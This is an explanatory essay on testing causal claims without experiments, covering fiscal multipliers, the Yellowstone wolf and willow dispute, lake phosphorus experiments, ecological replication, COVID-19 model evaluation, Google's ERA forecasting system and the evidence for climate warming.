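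Government spending is another case where national data are scarce. The multiplier is how many dollars output rises for each extra dollar the government spends. Estimates from wars, when spending rises for reasons unrelated to the business cycle, put it at 0.6 to 0.7. But almost all the information comes from the two world wars and Korea. When researchers use only data from after the Korean War, the confidence interval includes every remotely plausible value.

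Nakamura and Steinsson compared US states. When the country builds up its military, military spending rises much more in California than in Illinois, because California has more of the factories that supply it. They found that for each extra dollar spent in California relative to Illinois, California's relative output rose by about $1.50.

The local multiplier of 1.5 differs from the national one because comparing states removes anything that affects them all equally. In an invented example, California and Illinois have equal populations, and military spending rises by $100 per person in California and $20 in Illinois. Each dollar of spending adds $1.50 to local output, but the central bank responds by raising interest rates, which reduces output in each state by $60 per person.

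| | Extra spending | Local gain | Effect of higher rates | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | $100 | +$150 | −$60 | +$90 |
| Illinois | $20 | +$30 | −$60 | −$30 |
| Difference | $80 | +$120 | 0 | +$120 |
| Sum | $120 | +$180 | −$120 | +$60 |

The difference between the states gives a multiplier of 120 / 80 = 1.5, while the sum gives a national multiplier of 60 / 120 = 0.5.

### Local estimates as tests of models

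Nakamura and Steinsson argue that an estimate like this can still help answer national questions by ruling out some of the models economists use for them. They simulated the same military build-up in several models of an economy with many regions. The textbook real business cycle model, which leaves little role for demand, produced a local multiplier below 1, so the estimate of 1.5 counts against it. A Keynesian model in which demand matters more can match the estimate, and also implies a large national multiplier when interest rates are stuck at zero. National estimates of between 0.5 and 1 couldn't separate the two models, since both can produce them.

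Tax rebates provide a clearer example. The US government has sent households one-off payments at randomly assigned times, so researchers could compare those who had already been paid with those still waiting. Households spent about 25% of the money on nondurable goods, such as food, within three months. In a simple model where people can borrow and save freely, they would spread a windfall over the rest of their lives. Someone with 40 years to live and a $1,000 rebate would spend about $6 of it every three months, ignoring interest, compared with the estimated $250.

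The gap is large enough to rule out that model, regardless of what causes recessions or how often firms change their prices. But at least two other explanations fit the result. People may be unable to borrow and have their savings tied up in things like houses, or they may lack the self-control to save. The 25% figure doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't measure how a rebate affects the whole economy once shops hire more staff and the central bank reacts.

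## Wolves in Yellowstone and the limits of a single ecosystem

Ecologists who ask what wolves have done to Yellowstone National Park have only one park and one reintroduction to study, while economists who study minimum wages can compare dozens of states. Government hunting programmes had wiped out the park's wolves by about 1930, and wildlife officials released wolves from Canada there in 1995 and 1996. Willows and aspens have since grown taller in many places, but ecologists disagree about how large the recovery is and how much of it the wolves caused.

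The textbook explanation is a trophic cascade, in which a predator affects plants by changing the number or behaviour of the animals that eat them. Wolves kill elk, the remaining elk eat fewer young shoots, and willows and aspens grow too tall for elk to reach.

Ecologists have good evidence that elk limit the plants' growth. In the late 1990s, young aspens in the park grew tall only where elk couldn't easily reach them, such as behind fences or among fallen trunks. Ecologists have more trouble establishing how much wolves reduced the browsing, because many other things were also affecting the elk.

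### Many causes in one park

In *Changing aspen stand structure following large carnivore restoration in Yellowstone*, Painter, Beschta and Ripple (2025) describe many of the other changes in northern Yellowstone and attribute the aspen recovery largely to the return of predators.

| Change | What happened | Likely effect on willow and aspen |
|---|---|---|
| Hard winter, 1996–97 | Thousands of elk starved | Less browsing |
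| Hunting north of the park | Hunters killed many elk that left the park, until officials cut back and then ended the late-winter hunt | Less browsing |
| Bears and cougars | Cougars had been increasing since the 1980s, and in one study bears killed more elk calves than wolves did | Less browsing |
| Bison | Numbers rose greatly | More browsing |
| Drought, 2007–2011 | Soils dried out | Slower growth |
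| Lost beaver dams | Streams cut deeper and water tables fell | Slower growth |

The elk herd shrank sharply in 1996–97, when there were too few wolves to have caused much of the decline. The herd had recovered after earlier die-offs, but this time it kept shrinking, and Painter and colleagues attribute much of that continued decline to predation. Their argument is reasonable, but it compares one herd with its own past. Biologists estimated that wolves were soon killing more elk than hunters were. Even an exact count of kills wouldn't measure the wolves' effect on the herd, because some of those elk would otherwise have starved or been shot.

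Measuring more willows doesn't solve this problem, because all the willows in northern Yellowstone have lived through the same winters, hunting seasons and return of wolves. Similarly, aspens in Canada's Banff and Jasper National Parks failed to regrow when wolves were absent and recovered after they returned. That makes a coincidence less likely, but three parks are still very few, and nobody chose at random which ones would have wolves.

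Park rangers killed elk to reduce Yellowstone's herd until 1968, but Hurt reports in *Wolf Reintroduction to Yellowstone National Park Helped Restore Aspen Trees* that this did little for the aspens. Recent elk counts are about as low as those of the 1960s, so the difference in aspen recovery may be due to where the elk spend the winter. About 80% of the herd used to winter inside the park, while 70% to 80% now winter north of it. Wolves may have driven them out, but the end of the late-winter hunt may also have made the land outside safer.

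### From a doubling in height to a 1,500% increase

In *The strength of the Yellowstone trophic cascade after wolf reintroduction*, Ripple, Beschta and colleagues (2025) used willow heights that another group had recorded from 2001 to 2020 on 25 plots open to browsing. The average height rose from 92 to 192 centimetres.

Most studies of trophic cascades measure biomass, the amount of living material, and height is a poor guide to it. A shrub that doubles in every dimension has eight times the volume. Ripple and colleagues therefore converted each height into a crown volume, the space that the stems and leaves fill. Their formula came from Kauffman and Cummings, who had measured the height and width of about 50 willows:

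ln(volume) = 3.2511 × ln(height) − 1.1763

With volume in cubic metres and height in metres, this is roughly volume = 0.31 × height^3.25. The average volume rose from 0.3 to 4.8 cubic metres, an increase of about 1,500%. To compare this with other ecosystems, Ripple and colleagues calculated the log response ratio:

log response ratio = log₁₀(volume in 2020 / volume in 2001) = 1.21

This was higher than 82% of the 114 ratios in a global survey of trophic cascades. Using height alone, the ratio was 0.32.

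Part of the increase comes from unequal growth, because the formula gives tall willows disproportionately large volumes, so a few of them can raise the average a great deal. Two willows that are both 2 metres tall have an average volume of about 2.9 cubic metres. If one is 1 metre tall and the other 3 metres, their average height is the same but their average volume is about 5.6 cubic metres.

### The objections and Ripple's answer

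Nine months later, *Flawed analysis invalidates claim of a strong Yellowstone trophic cascade* (MacNulty, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) challenged almost every step. David Cooper had helped collect the height data. The paper cites a correction to the original paper that raised the 82% to about 98%, which made the disputed claim stronger.

MacNulty, Cooper and colleagues first criticize the formula. Kauffman and Cummings had calculated each willow's volume from its height and two widths, treating the crown as a dome (half an ellipsoid), and then used height to predict that volume. Because height is on both sides of the equation, the critics call the close fit circular and say the 1,500% figure adds no new evidence.

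They are right that the 1,500% figure uses no measurements from the plots other than height. But the formula isn't entirely circular. If a willow's width had nothing to do with its height, volume would rise only in proportion to height, with an exponent of about 1. The exponent is 3.25 because the taller willows Kauffman and Cummings measured were also much wider. Ripple and colleagues had to assume that the willows on their 25 plots widened in the same way.

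That assumption is doubtful for plants that elk and bison kept eating. Kauffman and Cummings had warned that their formula probably wouldn't work for moderately or heavily grazed willows. On these plots, animals had usually browsed more than a quarter of the shoots each year, and photographs show lopsided crowns with large gaps. Also, 38% of the willows used to develop the formula belonged to a species that didn't grow on the plots. However, if the formula overstated volume by the same percentage in 2001 and 2020, the error would cancel out of the ratio. MacNulty, Cooper and colleagues argue that the overstatement probably grew as the willows got taller, but they support this with photographs, not measured volumes.

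The plots also changed. Of the 22 plots that researchers measured in 2020, only three had measurements from 2001. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the willows on those three plots averaged 0.3 cubic metres in 2001 and those on the other 19 averaged 1.5, and then every willow tripled in volume. The average in 2020 would be:

(3 × 0.9 + 19 × 4.5) / 22 ≈ 4.0 cubic metres

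Dividing by the 2001 average of 0.3 gives an apparent 13-fold increase, although no willow more than tripled. The willows in the 19 plots could equally have started smaller, and the comparison would then understate their growth. Nobody measured those willows in 2001, so the size of the error is unknown. The same problem affects the doubling in average height.

MacNulty, Cooper and colleagues also object to the global ranking because it relies on a survey based on the assumption that plant communities had reached a stable state, whereas Yellowstone's willows are still changing. The ranking is therefore unreliable, but the cascade isn't necessarily weak, since the willows may keep growing. The critics also fault the paper for using photographs of places where willows did well and for crediting wolves without accounting for hunters.

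Ripple rejected the criticism in Live Science's *Did reintroducing Wolves to Yellowstone really cause an ecological cascade?*, saying that the methods were sound, the modelling approach was standard and the objections came from misunderstandings. His team was preparing a detailed reply. Ripple and colleagues had anticipated some of the objections in the original paper. They acknowledged that a comparison with an untreated area would have been stronger, and argued that starting in 2001 made their estimate cautious because willows had begun to recover in the late 1990s. They also cited a review in which 22 of 24 studies found growth or recovery in willows and similar plants. These points support the claim that plants recovered, but they don't answer the objection about unmatched plots.

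Jake Goheen, an ecologist who took no part in the dispute, told Live Science that the paper didn't provide enough evidence for a strong cascade affecting willows. He added that such a cascade could still exist.

### Aspens that started from zero

The aspen dispute is similar. Painter and colleagues surveyed 87 aspen stands (groups of trees) that researchers had first visited in 1997–98, when the plots in them had no saplings taller than 2 metres. By 2020–21, the plots averaged 1,460 saplings and small trees per hectare, and 43% of the stands contained trees with trunks 5 to 10 centimetres thick, the first such new growth since the 1940s.

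A ratio can't start from zero, so Painter and colleagues added half a sapling to each plot and reported a 152-fold increase. MacNulty, Brice and colleagues (2025), in *Overstating trophic cascade strength following large carnivore restoration in Yellowstone*, found a mistake in the arithmetic. Each plot covers 0.006 hectares, so the starting density should be:

0.5 / 0.006 = 83.3 saplings per hectare

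Painter and colleagues had used 9.6. The corrected increase is 1,460 / 83.3, or 17.5-fold. Even this figure depends on an arbitrary choice, because adding a tenth of a sapling would give an 88-fold increase for the same trees. The change from none to 1,460 saplings per hectare is easier to interpret.

The recovery was also uneven, which the average doesn't show. More than half the plots still had no saplings, and a fifth of the plots accounted for 79% of the average density. The 43% figure includes any stand with at least one suitable tree, while only 25% of stands had five or more young trees. Painter and colleagues had reported this variation, noting few or no saplings in 38% of stands and calling the recovery "widespread but highly variable".

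The two groups had already argued over how to choose trees. Ripple and Painter's group often measured the five tallest young aspens in each stand. In a 2022 study, Brice, Larsen and MacNulty found that this overstated regrowth by a factor of four to seven compared with random sampling. Painter's group replied in *Aspen recovery in northern Yellowstone* (2024) that the critics' own results supported the earlier findings of recovery. Measured recovery also depends on the cut-off height. In the data from Brice and colleagues, the share of stands whose typical young aspen was taller than 2 metres rose from 1% to 15%. With a cut-off of 3 metres, above which elk rarely browse, it rose from 0% to 6%.

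MacNulty, Brice and colleagues say that researchers largely agree a cascade occurred. The debate is now about how strong it was and how much wolves, bears, cougars and human hunters each contributed. Better sampling can help estimate the cascade's strength, but it can't separate the effects of the different predators.

### Fences and artificial dams

The willow heights that Ripple and colleagues used came from plots connected with an experiment that began in 2001. Hobbs and colleagues (2024) report its results in *Does restoring apex predators to food webs restore ecosystems?* At four sites along small streams, researchers fenced some plots to keep out elk and bison, and built small dams on some stretches to raise the water table as beavers once did, so that each plot had a fence, a dam, both or neither.

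This design can distinguish between two explanations for short willows, too much browsing and too little water. Suppose the average growth over the experiment was as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Open to browsing | Fenced |
|---|---|---|
| No dam | 60 cm | 90 cm |
| Dam | 80 cm | 200 cm |

If a fence added 30 centimetres of willow growth without a dam and 120 with one, willows would need both protection and water, and wolves alone couldn't restore them. Monitoring ordinary streams would have supplied only the 60-centimetre figure.

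After ten years, Marshall, Hobbs and Cooper reported in 2013 that reducing browsing wasn't enough to restore willows along these streams without also raising the water table. After 20 years, Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the return of large carnivores had produced a relatively weak cascade. They attributed the willows' limited growth to low groundwater and continued browsing by elk and bison.

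Ripple and colleagues point to one site where the fence seems to have made little difference by 2020. Willows inside the fence averaged 85 centimetres tall in 2002 and 195 in 2020, while those outside averaged 68 and 165. They take the small gap as a sign that elk were no longer holding back the willows outside. But the protected willows still averaged under 2 metres after 19 years, which suggests that something besides browsing limited their growth.

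The experiment had only four sites, so one unusual stream can affect the result a good deal. Willows along larger rivers may also respond differently. The fences keep out both elk and bison, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. It also can't show why there were fewer elk, because every plot was in a park with wolves, bears and cougars, next to land where people hunted. To test the wolves' effect directly, ecologists would have to add or remove wolves in several comparable places.

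### Half a lake with phosphorus

Ecologists have settled a dispute by experimenting on an entire ecosystem. In the 1960s, thick blooms of algae were spoiling lakes in North America, including Lake Erie. Many scientists blamed phosphorus from sewage and detergents. Others, with support from detergent makers, argued that carbon was the main limit on algae growth, so removing phosphates from detergents would achieve little.

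Experiments in bottles couldn't settle the matter because a bottle has no lake bed and exchanges little gas with the air. David Schindler and his colleagues used real lakes at the Experimental Lakes Area in north-western Ontario. In 1973 they hung a plastic curtain across the narrow middle of Lake 226 and added carbon and nitrogen to both halves, but phosphorus to only one. The half with phosphorus turned green with algae within months, while the other stayed much clearer. Schindler published the result in 1974, and an aerial photograph of the two halves became well known.

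One lake was enough because the effect was huge and fast, and because the other half of the lake had the same weather and much the same history. The researchers also changed what governments were considering controlling. In Yellowstone, elk and wolves roam over hundreds of square kilometres and trees take decades to grow, so an equivalent test would be far larger and slower.

Even after the experiment, researchers still argue about whether some lakes and coastal waters need limits on nitrogen as well as phosphorus. In neighbouring Lake 227, Schindler's team stopped adding nitrogen in 1990 but kept adding phosphorus. They reported that algae remained abundant, partly because some kinds can take nitrogen from the air. Critics doubt that this result applies to larger lakes and estuaries.

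### How often would ecological results hold up?

The Yellowstone groups reached different conclusions partly because they analysed similar data in different ways. *Same data, different analysts* (Gould et al., 2025) tested how common such differences are by giving two unpublished datasets to 174 teams of ecologists and evolutionary biologists. Teams used one dataset to examine whether blue tit chicks grow less when they have more siblings in the nest, and the other to examine how grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings.

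For the blue tits, most teams found that chicks with more siblings grew less, but the estimates ranged from a large effect to almost none, and a few were significant in the opposite direction. For the eucalyptus seedlings, the average effect was close to zero, but about a third of the estimates were significant, some positive and some negative. Reviewers who rated the methods did not consistently give lower marks to analyses with unusual results, so peer review would not have identified them.

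Ecologists rarely collect new data to check whether a result appears again. *A large-scale in silico replication of ecological and evolutionary studies* (Yang, van Zwet and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that found only 11 replication studies in the field, four of which claimed success. Yang and colleagues instead estimated the success rate statistically from 88,218 results in 12,927 studies.

Their method starts with each result's z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Each z-statistic is the true effect, measured in standard errors, plus random noise whose spread is known. They removed that spread from the whole collection to estimate how large the true effects tend to be. They then calculated how often an exact repeat of a study would find a significant effect in the same direction.

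| p-value of the original result | Estimated chance of successful replication |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 38% |
| 0.01 | 56% |
| 0.001 | 75% |
| 0.0001 | 85% |

If a result with a p-value of 0.05 had measured the true effect exactly, a repeat would succeed half the time. The estimated success rate is lower because luck often inflates the measured effect in results that just reach significance. A repeat would need about seven times as much data to have a 75% chance of success.

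Even these figures are probably too high. Yang and colleagues assumed researchers publish all their results, although there is evidence that they publish the striking ones more readily. Yang's team also assumed a study would be repeated under identical conditions, which is seldom possible outdoors. A failed repeat doesn't prove the original wrong, since many studies have low statistical power.

### Forecasts that ecologists can check within weeks

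Ecologists can get many more test cases by forecasting things that change every day. The US National Ecological Observatory Network (NEON) takes standard measurements at 81 sites. Since 2021 the Ecological Forecasting Initiative, a network of researchers, has run an open contest to predict these measurements. Entrants submit forecasts before the data exist, and the organisers score them with the continuous ranked probability score, which meteorologists also use.

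Instruments automatically measure some of the targets, including water temperature, dissolved oxygen, the greenness of trees and the exchange of carbon between land and air, so entrants can learn within weeks how well they did on these. The contest also covers ticks and ground beetles, but field crews must collect them and specialists sort and identify them, so those scores can take months.

Simple baselines were hard to beat in the early results. Wheeler and colleagues (2024) analysed 192,536 predictions of how green the trees would be in spring at eight forest sites. The most accurate models used the average for the same day in past years. Olsson and colleagues (2025) examined more than 100,000 forecasts, up to 30 days ahead, at seven lake sites. Ten of 29 models beat the baselines for water temperature, and six of 15 did so for dissolved oxygen.

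A contest like this can identify a better model of lake temperature in a year or two, even though these forecasts, like weather forecasts, aren't fully independent. To test a model that predicts how Yellowstone's willows would respond to the loss of wolves, someone would have to remove the wolves and then wait for the willows to grow.

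## Epidemic models during COVID-19

In March 2020, governments had days to choose a response to COVID-19, and nobody could run the epidemic twice to compare the options. Some governments relied partly on computer simulations, some of which described futures that nobody will ever observe. But researchers can score other epidemic models every week, as meteorologists score weather forecasts.

### Four ways to check a simulation

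Modellers use "verification" narrowly, to mean checking that a program correctly carries out the calculations its designers intended. For example, if a programmer sets the chance of transmission to zero, nobody in the simulation should catch the virus from anyone else. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) argue that modellers can verify code with high confidence, and that the main bottleneck is validation, which tests the model against the real world.

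Before validating a model, researchers usually calibrate it by adjusting uncertain numbers, such as how easily the virus spreads, until the output matches known data. They chose the numbers to produce that match, so it doesn't test the model. Validation needs out-of-sample data, meaning data that wasn't used in the calibration.

The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that evaluators should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. A model that reliably predicts next week's hospital admissions may be enough for a manager planning shifts but useless to a minister deciding whether to close schools.

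### Can anyone prove a model of an epidemic?

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true. Such systems are open, meaning that influences the model leaves out can always affect them. Different models can also produce the same output. A true model would match the data, but concluding that a model is true because it matches the data is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Agreement with observations can therefore only partly confirm a model.

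If a virus kills 1% of the people it infects, 100 deaths imply about 10,000 infections, but if it kills 0.1%, they imply about 100,000. Models built on either assumption can fit the same death count. In March 2020, José Lourenço and colleagues at Oxford fitted a simple model to early British deaths and found that more than half the population could already have caught the virus. A survey of about 100,000 adults in England that summer found antibodies in only about 6%, which ruled this out.

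Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, notes that some modellers considered validation essential and others thought it impossible. He argued that validating a model means showing that it meets stated performance requirements for its intended use, not that it is true. Other critics reply that the logical objection to validation applies to every scientific theory, yet people have good reason to trust some theories more than others.

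These replies answer the demand for proof, but policymakers often want to use a model under conditions that have never occurred, and a modeller can show only that it performed well under past conditions. Lucas raised the same problem about economic models.

### Report 9

The best-known simulation of the pandemic appears in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, which Imperial College London published on 16 March 2020 as its Report 9. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) used a program they had developed for pandemic influenza to simulate each person in Great Britain and the United States. The program used census data to place people in households, schools and workplaces. In the simulation, about a third of transmission happened at home, a third at school or work, and the rest in the wider community.

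CEBM's *Impact assessment of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality* (2020) lists several of the assumptions. The team assumed that the incubation period was 5.1 days and that people with symptoms were 50% more infectious than people without. They set R₀, the average number of people each case would infect in a population with no immunity, at 2.4, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They assumed about 0.9% of infected people would die, and they calibrated the start of the epidemic so that simulated deaths matched those recorded by 14 March.

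The model projected that 81% of the population would catch the virus if governments took no measures and people didn't change their behaviour. Links Medicus' *Impact of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions to Reduce COVID19 Mortality and Healthcare Demand* (2020) quotes the projected death tolls as about 510,000 in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, not counting extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals.

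A reader could check the rough size of these figures without the program. In the simplest epidemic model, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and the share z of people who eventually catch the virus satisfies:

z = 1 − e^(−R₀ × z)

With R₀ = 2.4, z is about 0.88, a little above Imperial's 81%. Great Britain has about 65 million people, so Imperial's own share gives:

65 million × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 474,000 deaths

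Outsiders couldn't inspect the program until the team released a cleaned-up version that spring. Programmers criticised it, partly because repeated runs with the same settings could give different results. Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher, then reran it and got results close to the published ones. His check was good evidence that the program produced the report's numbers, but it couldn't show whether the assumed reproduction number of 2.4 and infection fatality rate of 0.9% were right.

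### The epidemic that nobody saw

On the day Report 9 came out, the British government asked people to avoid unnecessary contact, and a week later it ordered them to stay at home. By the end of August 2020 the UK had recorded fewer than 60,000 deaths. Report 9's figure of 510,000 was for a country that did nothing, and Britain had done a great deal, partly because of projections like this one. Deaths without a response are a counterfactual, like the risk that the woman on blood-pressure pills would face without them. Some critics nevertheless treated the gap between the two numbers as proof of a huge error.

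Deaths could have been low because of the lockdown, because people were cautious anyway, or because the virus was less deadly than the team had assumed. The antibody survey showed that most people were still susceptible in the summer, so the first wave can't have ended because too few people were left to infect. Sweden, which closed much less, didn't provide the missing observation either, because it banned large gatherings and many Swedes stayed home by choice.

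The later death count wouldn't have refuted a much worse projection either, such as 5 million British deaths. The evidence against that figure would have come from its assumptions. If 81% of the population had been infected, the virus would have had to kill more than 9% of them to cause 5 million deaths.

Researchers could test several parts of Report 9 in this way:

- **Fatality rate.** The English antibody survey and the recorded deaths together implied a rate of around 1%, close to the assumed 0.9%.
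- **Speed of spread.** Ken Rice and colleagues at Edinburgh found later in 2020 that the model would have forecast British deaths well with an R₀ of about 3.5, which is outside the range the team had tried. Rice's group chose 3.5 after seeing the deaths, so the good fit was a calibration and not a validation.
- **Rebound.** Ferguson's team predicted that infections would return if governments relaxed strict measures, and they did return in the autumn. Rival models predicted this too, so it did little to separate them.

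Small changes to the inputs could also change the projections a great deal. Wouter Edeling and colleagues (2021) examined the program's 940 parameters and found 19 that mattered most. The program could magnify uncertainty about these 19 by up to 300% in its output.

Whether that made the model inadequate depends on the question it was used to answer. In March 2020, ministers were deciding whether to slow the epidemic or suppress it. The model projected that even under the best slowing strategy, patients would need about eight times as many critical-care beds as hospitals could provide in a surge. Even if it had overstated demand threefold, hospitals would still have been overwhelmed. But the model was a poor guide to the number of deaths by September, and it didn't estimate the economic or social costs of a lockdown.

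### Weekly forecasts in one format

Short-term forecasts are much easier to check. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has supported since March 2020, collects them from universities, companies and government teams. CDC's *Behind the Model* describes the current procedure, in which teams forecast hospital admissions each week for that week and the next three. They submit at least 23 quantiles, which are values that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability. The hub combines the submissions into an ensemble forecast by taking their median.

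The hub scores each forecast with the weighted interval score (WIS), where lower is better. The 23 quantiles provide a median and 11 intervals around it. An 80% interval, for instance, should miss the outcome 20% of the time, so its allowed miss rate, α, is 0.2. The score for one interval is:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance from the interval to the outcome

The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the interval. With K intervals:

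WIS = [½ × |outcome − median| + sum of (α/2) × interval score] / (K + ½)

Suppose two teams both give a median of 100 admissions and, to keep the example short, a single 80% interval.

| Outcome | WIS with interval 80–130 | WIS with interval 60–160 |
|---|---|---|
| 110 admissions | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| 150 admissions | 33.3 | 23.3 |

A team with a narrow interval scores better when the outcome falls inside it and worse when it doesn't. With many intervals, the weighted interval score (WIS) approximates the continuous ranked probability score, so it also rewards teams for reporting their uncertainty honestly.

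### How well the hub forecast

According to *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025), the hub's ensemble had an average WIS of 14.6 for COVID-19 admissions, 41% better than a naive baseline's 24.8. For influenza, the corresponding ensemble scored 19.6, only 12% better than the baseline's 22.3.

Estee Cramer and colleagues (2022) evaluated the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's forecasts of deaths and found that errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead. Velma Lopez and colleagues (2024) found that the 95% prediction intervals for cases contained the actual number less than half the time while the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing, which was when people most needed forecasts.

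Combining models helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines correlated errors among COVID-19 models and what they cost an ensemble. If n models have errors with the same variance and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the variance of their average error is:

variance of average = variance of one model × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Averaging ten models with independent errors cuts the error variance by 90% compared with a single model. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten models cuts it by only 18%, less than the 50% from averaging two independent models. The hub uses a median instead of an average, but a median also can't remove an error that every model shares.

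### Projections that depend on assumptions

For longer horizons, a separate group, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, asked teams to project what would happen under stated assumptions. A round might have four scenarios, combining fast or slow vaccination with the presence or absence of a more contagious variant. Researchers could later score the projections for the scenario closest to what had happened, which nobody could do with Report 9's scenario of no response.

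*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub* (Howerton et al., 2023) found that the scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks before an unexpected variant made them obsolete. While the assumptions held, the combined projection's intervals contained the outcome about as often as they should, and the combined projection was more reliable than any single model. When the assumptions failed, a wrong projection was little evidence of a model's quality, because the model had projected what would happen under conditions that did not occur.

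Even when a scenario projection is accurate, only one of its four scenarios has been tested. If vaccination is fast, nobody observes how many people would have died under slow vaccination, so the projected benefit of vaccinating faster remains untested.

A forecast of a total can also be right even when expectations about its parts are wrong. In August 2025, CDC expected the combined peak of COVID-19, influenza and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus) hospitalisations that winter to be within 20% of the previous season's. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that it was, although the individual diseases didn't behave as experts had expected.

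### Google's machine-written models

In 2025, Google researchers used the Forecast Hub to test Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), an AI system that writes scientific software (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025, *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*). A language model receives a description of the task, the data and a scoring rule, and writes a forecasting program. ERA runs and scores the program, picks one of the programs written so far, and prompts the language model to improve it. In each COVID-19 run, ERA repeated these steps until it had about 2,000 programs.

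The method is called tree search because each new program branches off an earlier one. To choose which program to improve next, ERA calculates:

priority = rank score + (1/number of programs) × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this program)

The search chooses which program to build on using two terms. One is the program's rank score, which rises with its forecasting performance. The other is higher for programs that the search has rarely built on, so the search can return to them when the programs it has been working from stop improving. Researchers can also put ideas into the instructions. The Google team gave ERA short descriptions of other teams' methods and had it combine them in pairs.

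Aygün and colleagues reported two tests of ERA on past data. In the first, which covered the 2024–25 season, ERA chose a model for each forecast date using the six preceding weeks. The chosen models had an average weighted interval score of 26, compared with 29 for the hub's ensemble (lower is better). In the second, 14 of ERA's programs beat the ensemble, and ten of those 14 combined two existing methods.

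The result for the 14 programs is weaker than it looks, because each program's 624 forecasts (3 forecast dates × 4 horizons × 52 states and territories) covered at most six different weeks. The team had also tried more than 30 programs, so some of the 14 may have won by luck, as with trading strategies.

### The revised hospital data

The season-long result had a different weakness. Aygün and colleagues used the data as they stood on 1 May 2025 for the whole season, and said so in their methods, while the hub's teams had only the figures available each week. Hospitals report late and correct their figures, so the first available number can differ a great deal from the final one.

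*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) grouped the forecasts by how much the latest available figure later changed. A ratio below 1 means Google's model did better than the ensemble.

| Later revision of the latest figure | Share of forecasts | Google's WIS / ensemble's WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
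| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Google's advantage was largest where it had the most extra information and vanished where it had almost none. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for 20% of the total gain. Bracher and Funk conclude that the leak explains nearly all of the reported 11% improvement. They didn't rerun ERA on the original figures, a more direct test, and large revisions cluster around holidays, when forecasting may be harder for other reasons. Still, a model that was truly 11% better should have kept some of its lead where the data hardly changed.

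### A live season

Live forecasts can't use data revisions published later. Google began submitting weekly influenza forecasts in November 2025 and soon added COVID-19 and RSV. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble of machine-written models consistently matched or beat CDC's ensembles for all three diseases. In May 2026, Dorfman and Brenner claimed in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that Google's forecasts had the best season-average accuracy for each disease.

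These are Google's own accounts. Google Research (2026) says that Nicholas Reich, who runs the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19, is a consultant on the project, and he also co-wrote the paper with Martinson. But other people can check the claim against *Recent scores* (2026), where the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University scores Google's COVID-19 entry alongside its competitors. Bracher and Funk, who had rejected the earlier result, call the live performance convincing.

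They see no contradiction, because Google had substantially revised its method and models' relative performance fluctuates over time. This fluctuation is also a reason to wait for more seasons. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that no type of model consistently forecast influenza best, while CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. A single winter provides thousands of scores, but they aren't independent, because the states go through much the same waves.

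The ranking may also depend on the scale used to measure errors. Google Research's published leaderboard results use the logarithm of admissions, so forecasting 200 when 100 people are admitted counts as the same error as forecasting 2,000 when 1,000 are admitted. On the ordinary scale, errors in large states count for more.

The hub had set the target, opponents and scoring rule before Google entered, so readers didn't have to trust Google to choose them. It also set a weekly deadline. CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2025) notes that the hub stores submissions in a public repository, so a team can't quietly replace a forecast after seeing the outcome. The ensemble was a demanding benchmark because it combined the work of many experienced teams.

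The hub can't use the same method to check a claim about what closing schools would do, because each state reports hospital admissions only under the policy it chose.

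## How climate science reached agreement without controlled experiments

Nobody can observe a second Earth where people burned no fossil fuels. Climate scientists still agree that people have caused the recent warming, because laboratory measurements, predictions made long before the outcomes were known, and records from thermometers, balloons and satellites all support that conclusion. Each kind of evidence can be wrong, but mostly for different reasons. Scientists agree less about how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause.

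### Carbon dioxide and the cooling stratosphere

In 1859 John Tyndall found in his laboratory that carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, the form in which Earth gives off heat. Sunlight mostly passes through the gas. As *Fermi Resonance and the Quantum Mechanical Basis of Global Warming* (2024) explains, adding carbon dioxide means that heat escapes to space from higher, colder air, which radiates less. Earth then absorbs more energy than it gives off until it warms. Physicists call this initial imbalance radiative forcing, and it grows with the logarithm of the concentration:

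forcing = α × ln(new concentration / old concentration)

A common estimate of the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide is 3.7 watts per square metre, so α is about 5.3. The rise from 280 parts per million before industrialisation to 415 in recent years gives a forcing of 5.3 × ln(415/280) ≈ 2.1 watts per square metre.

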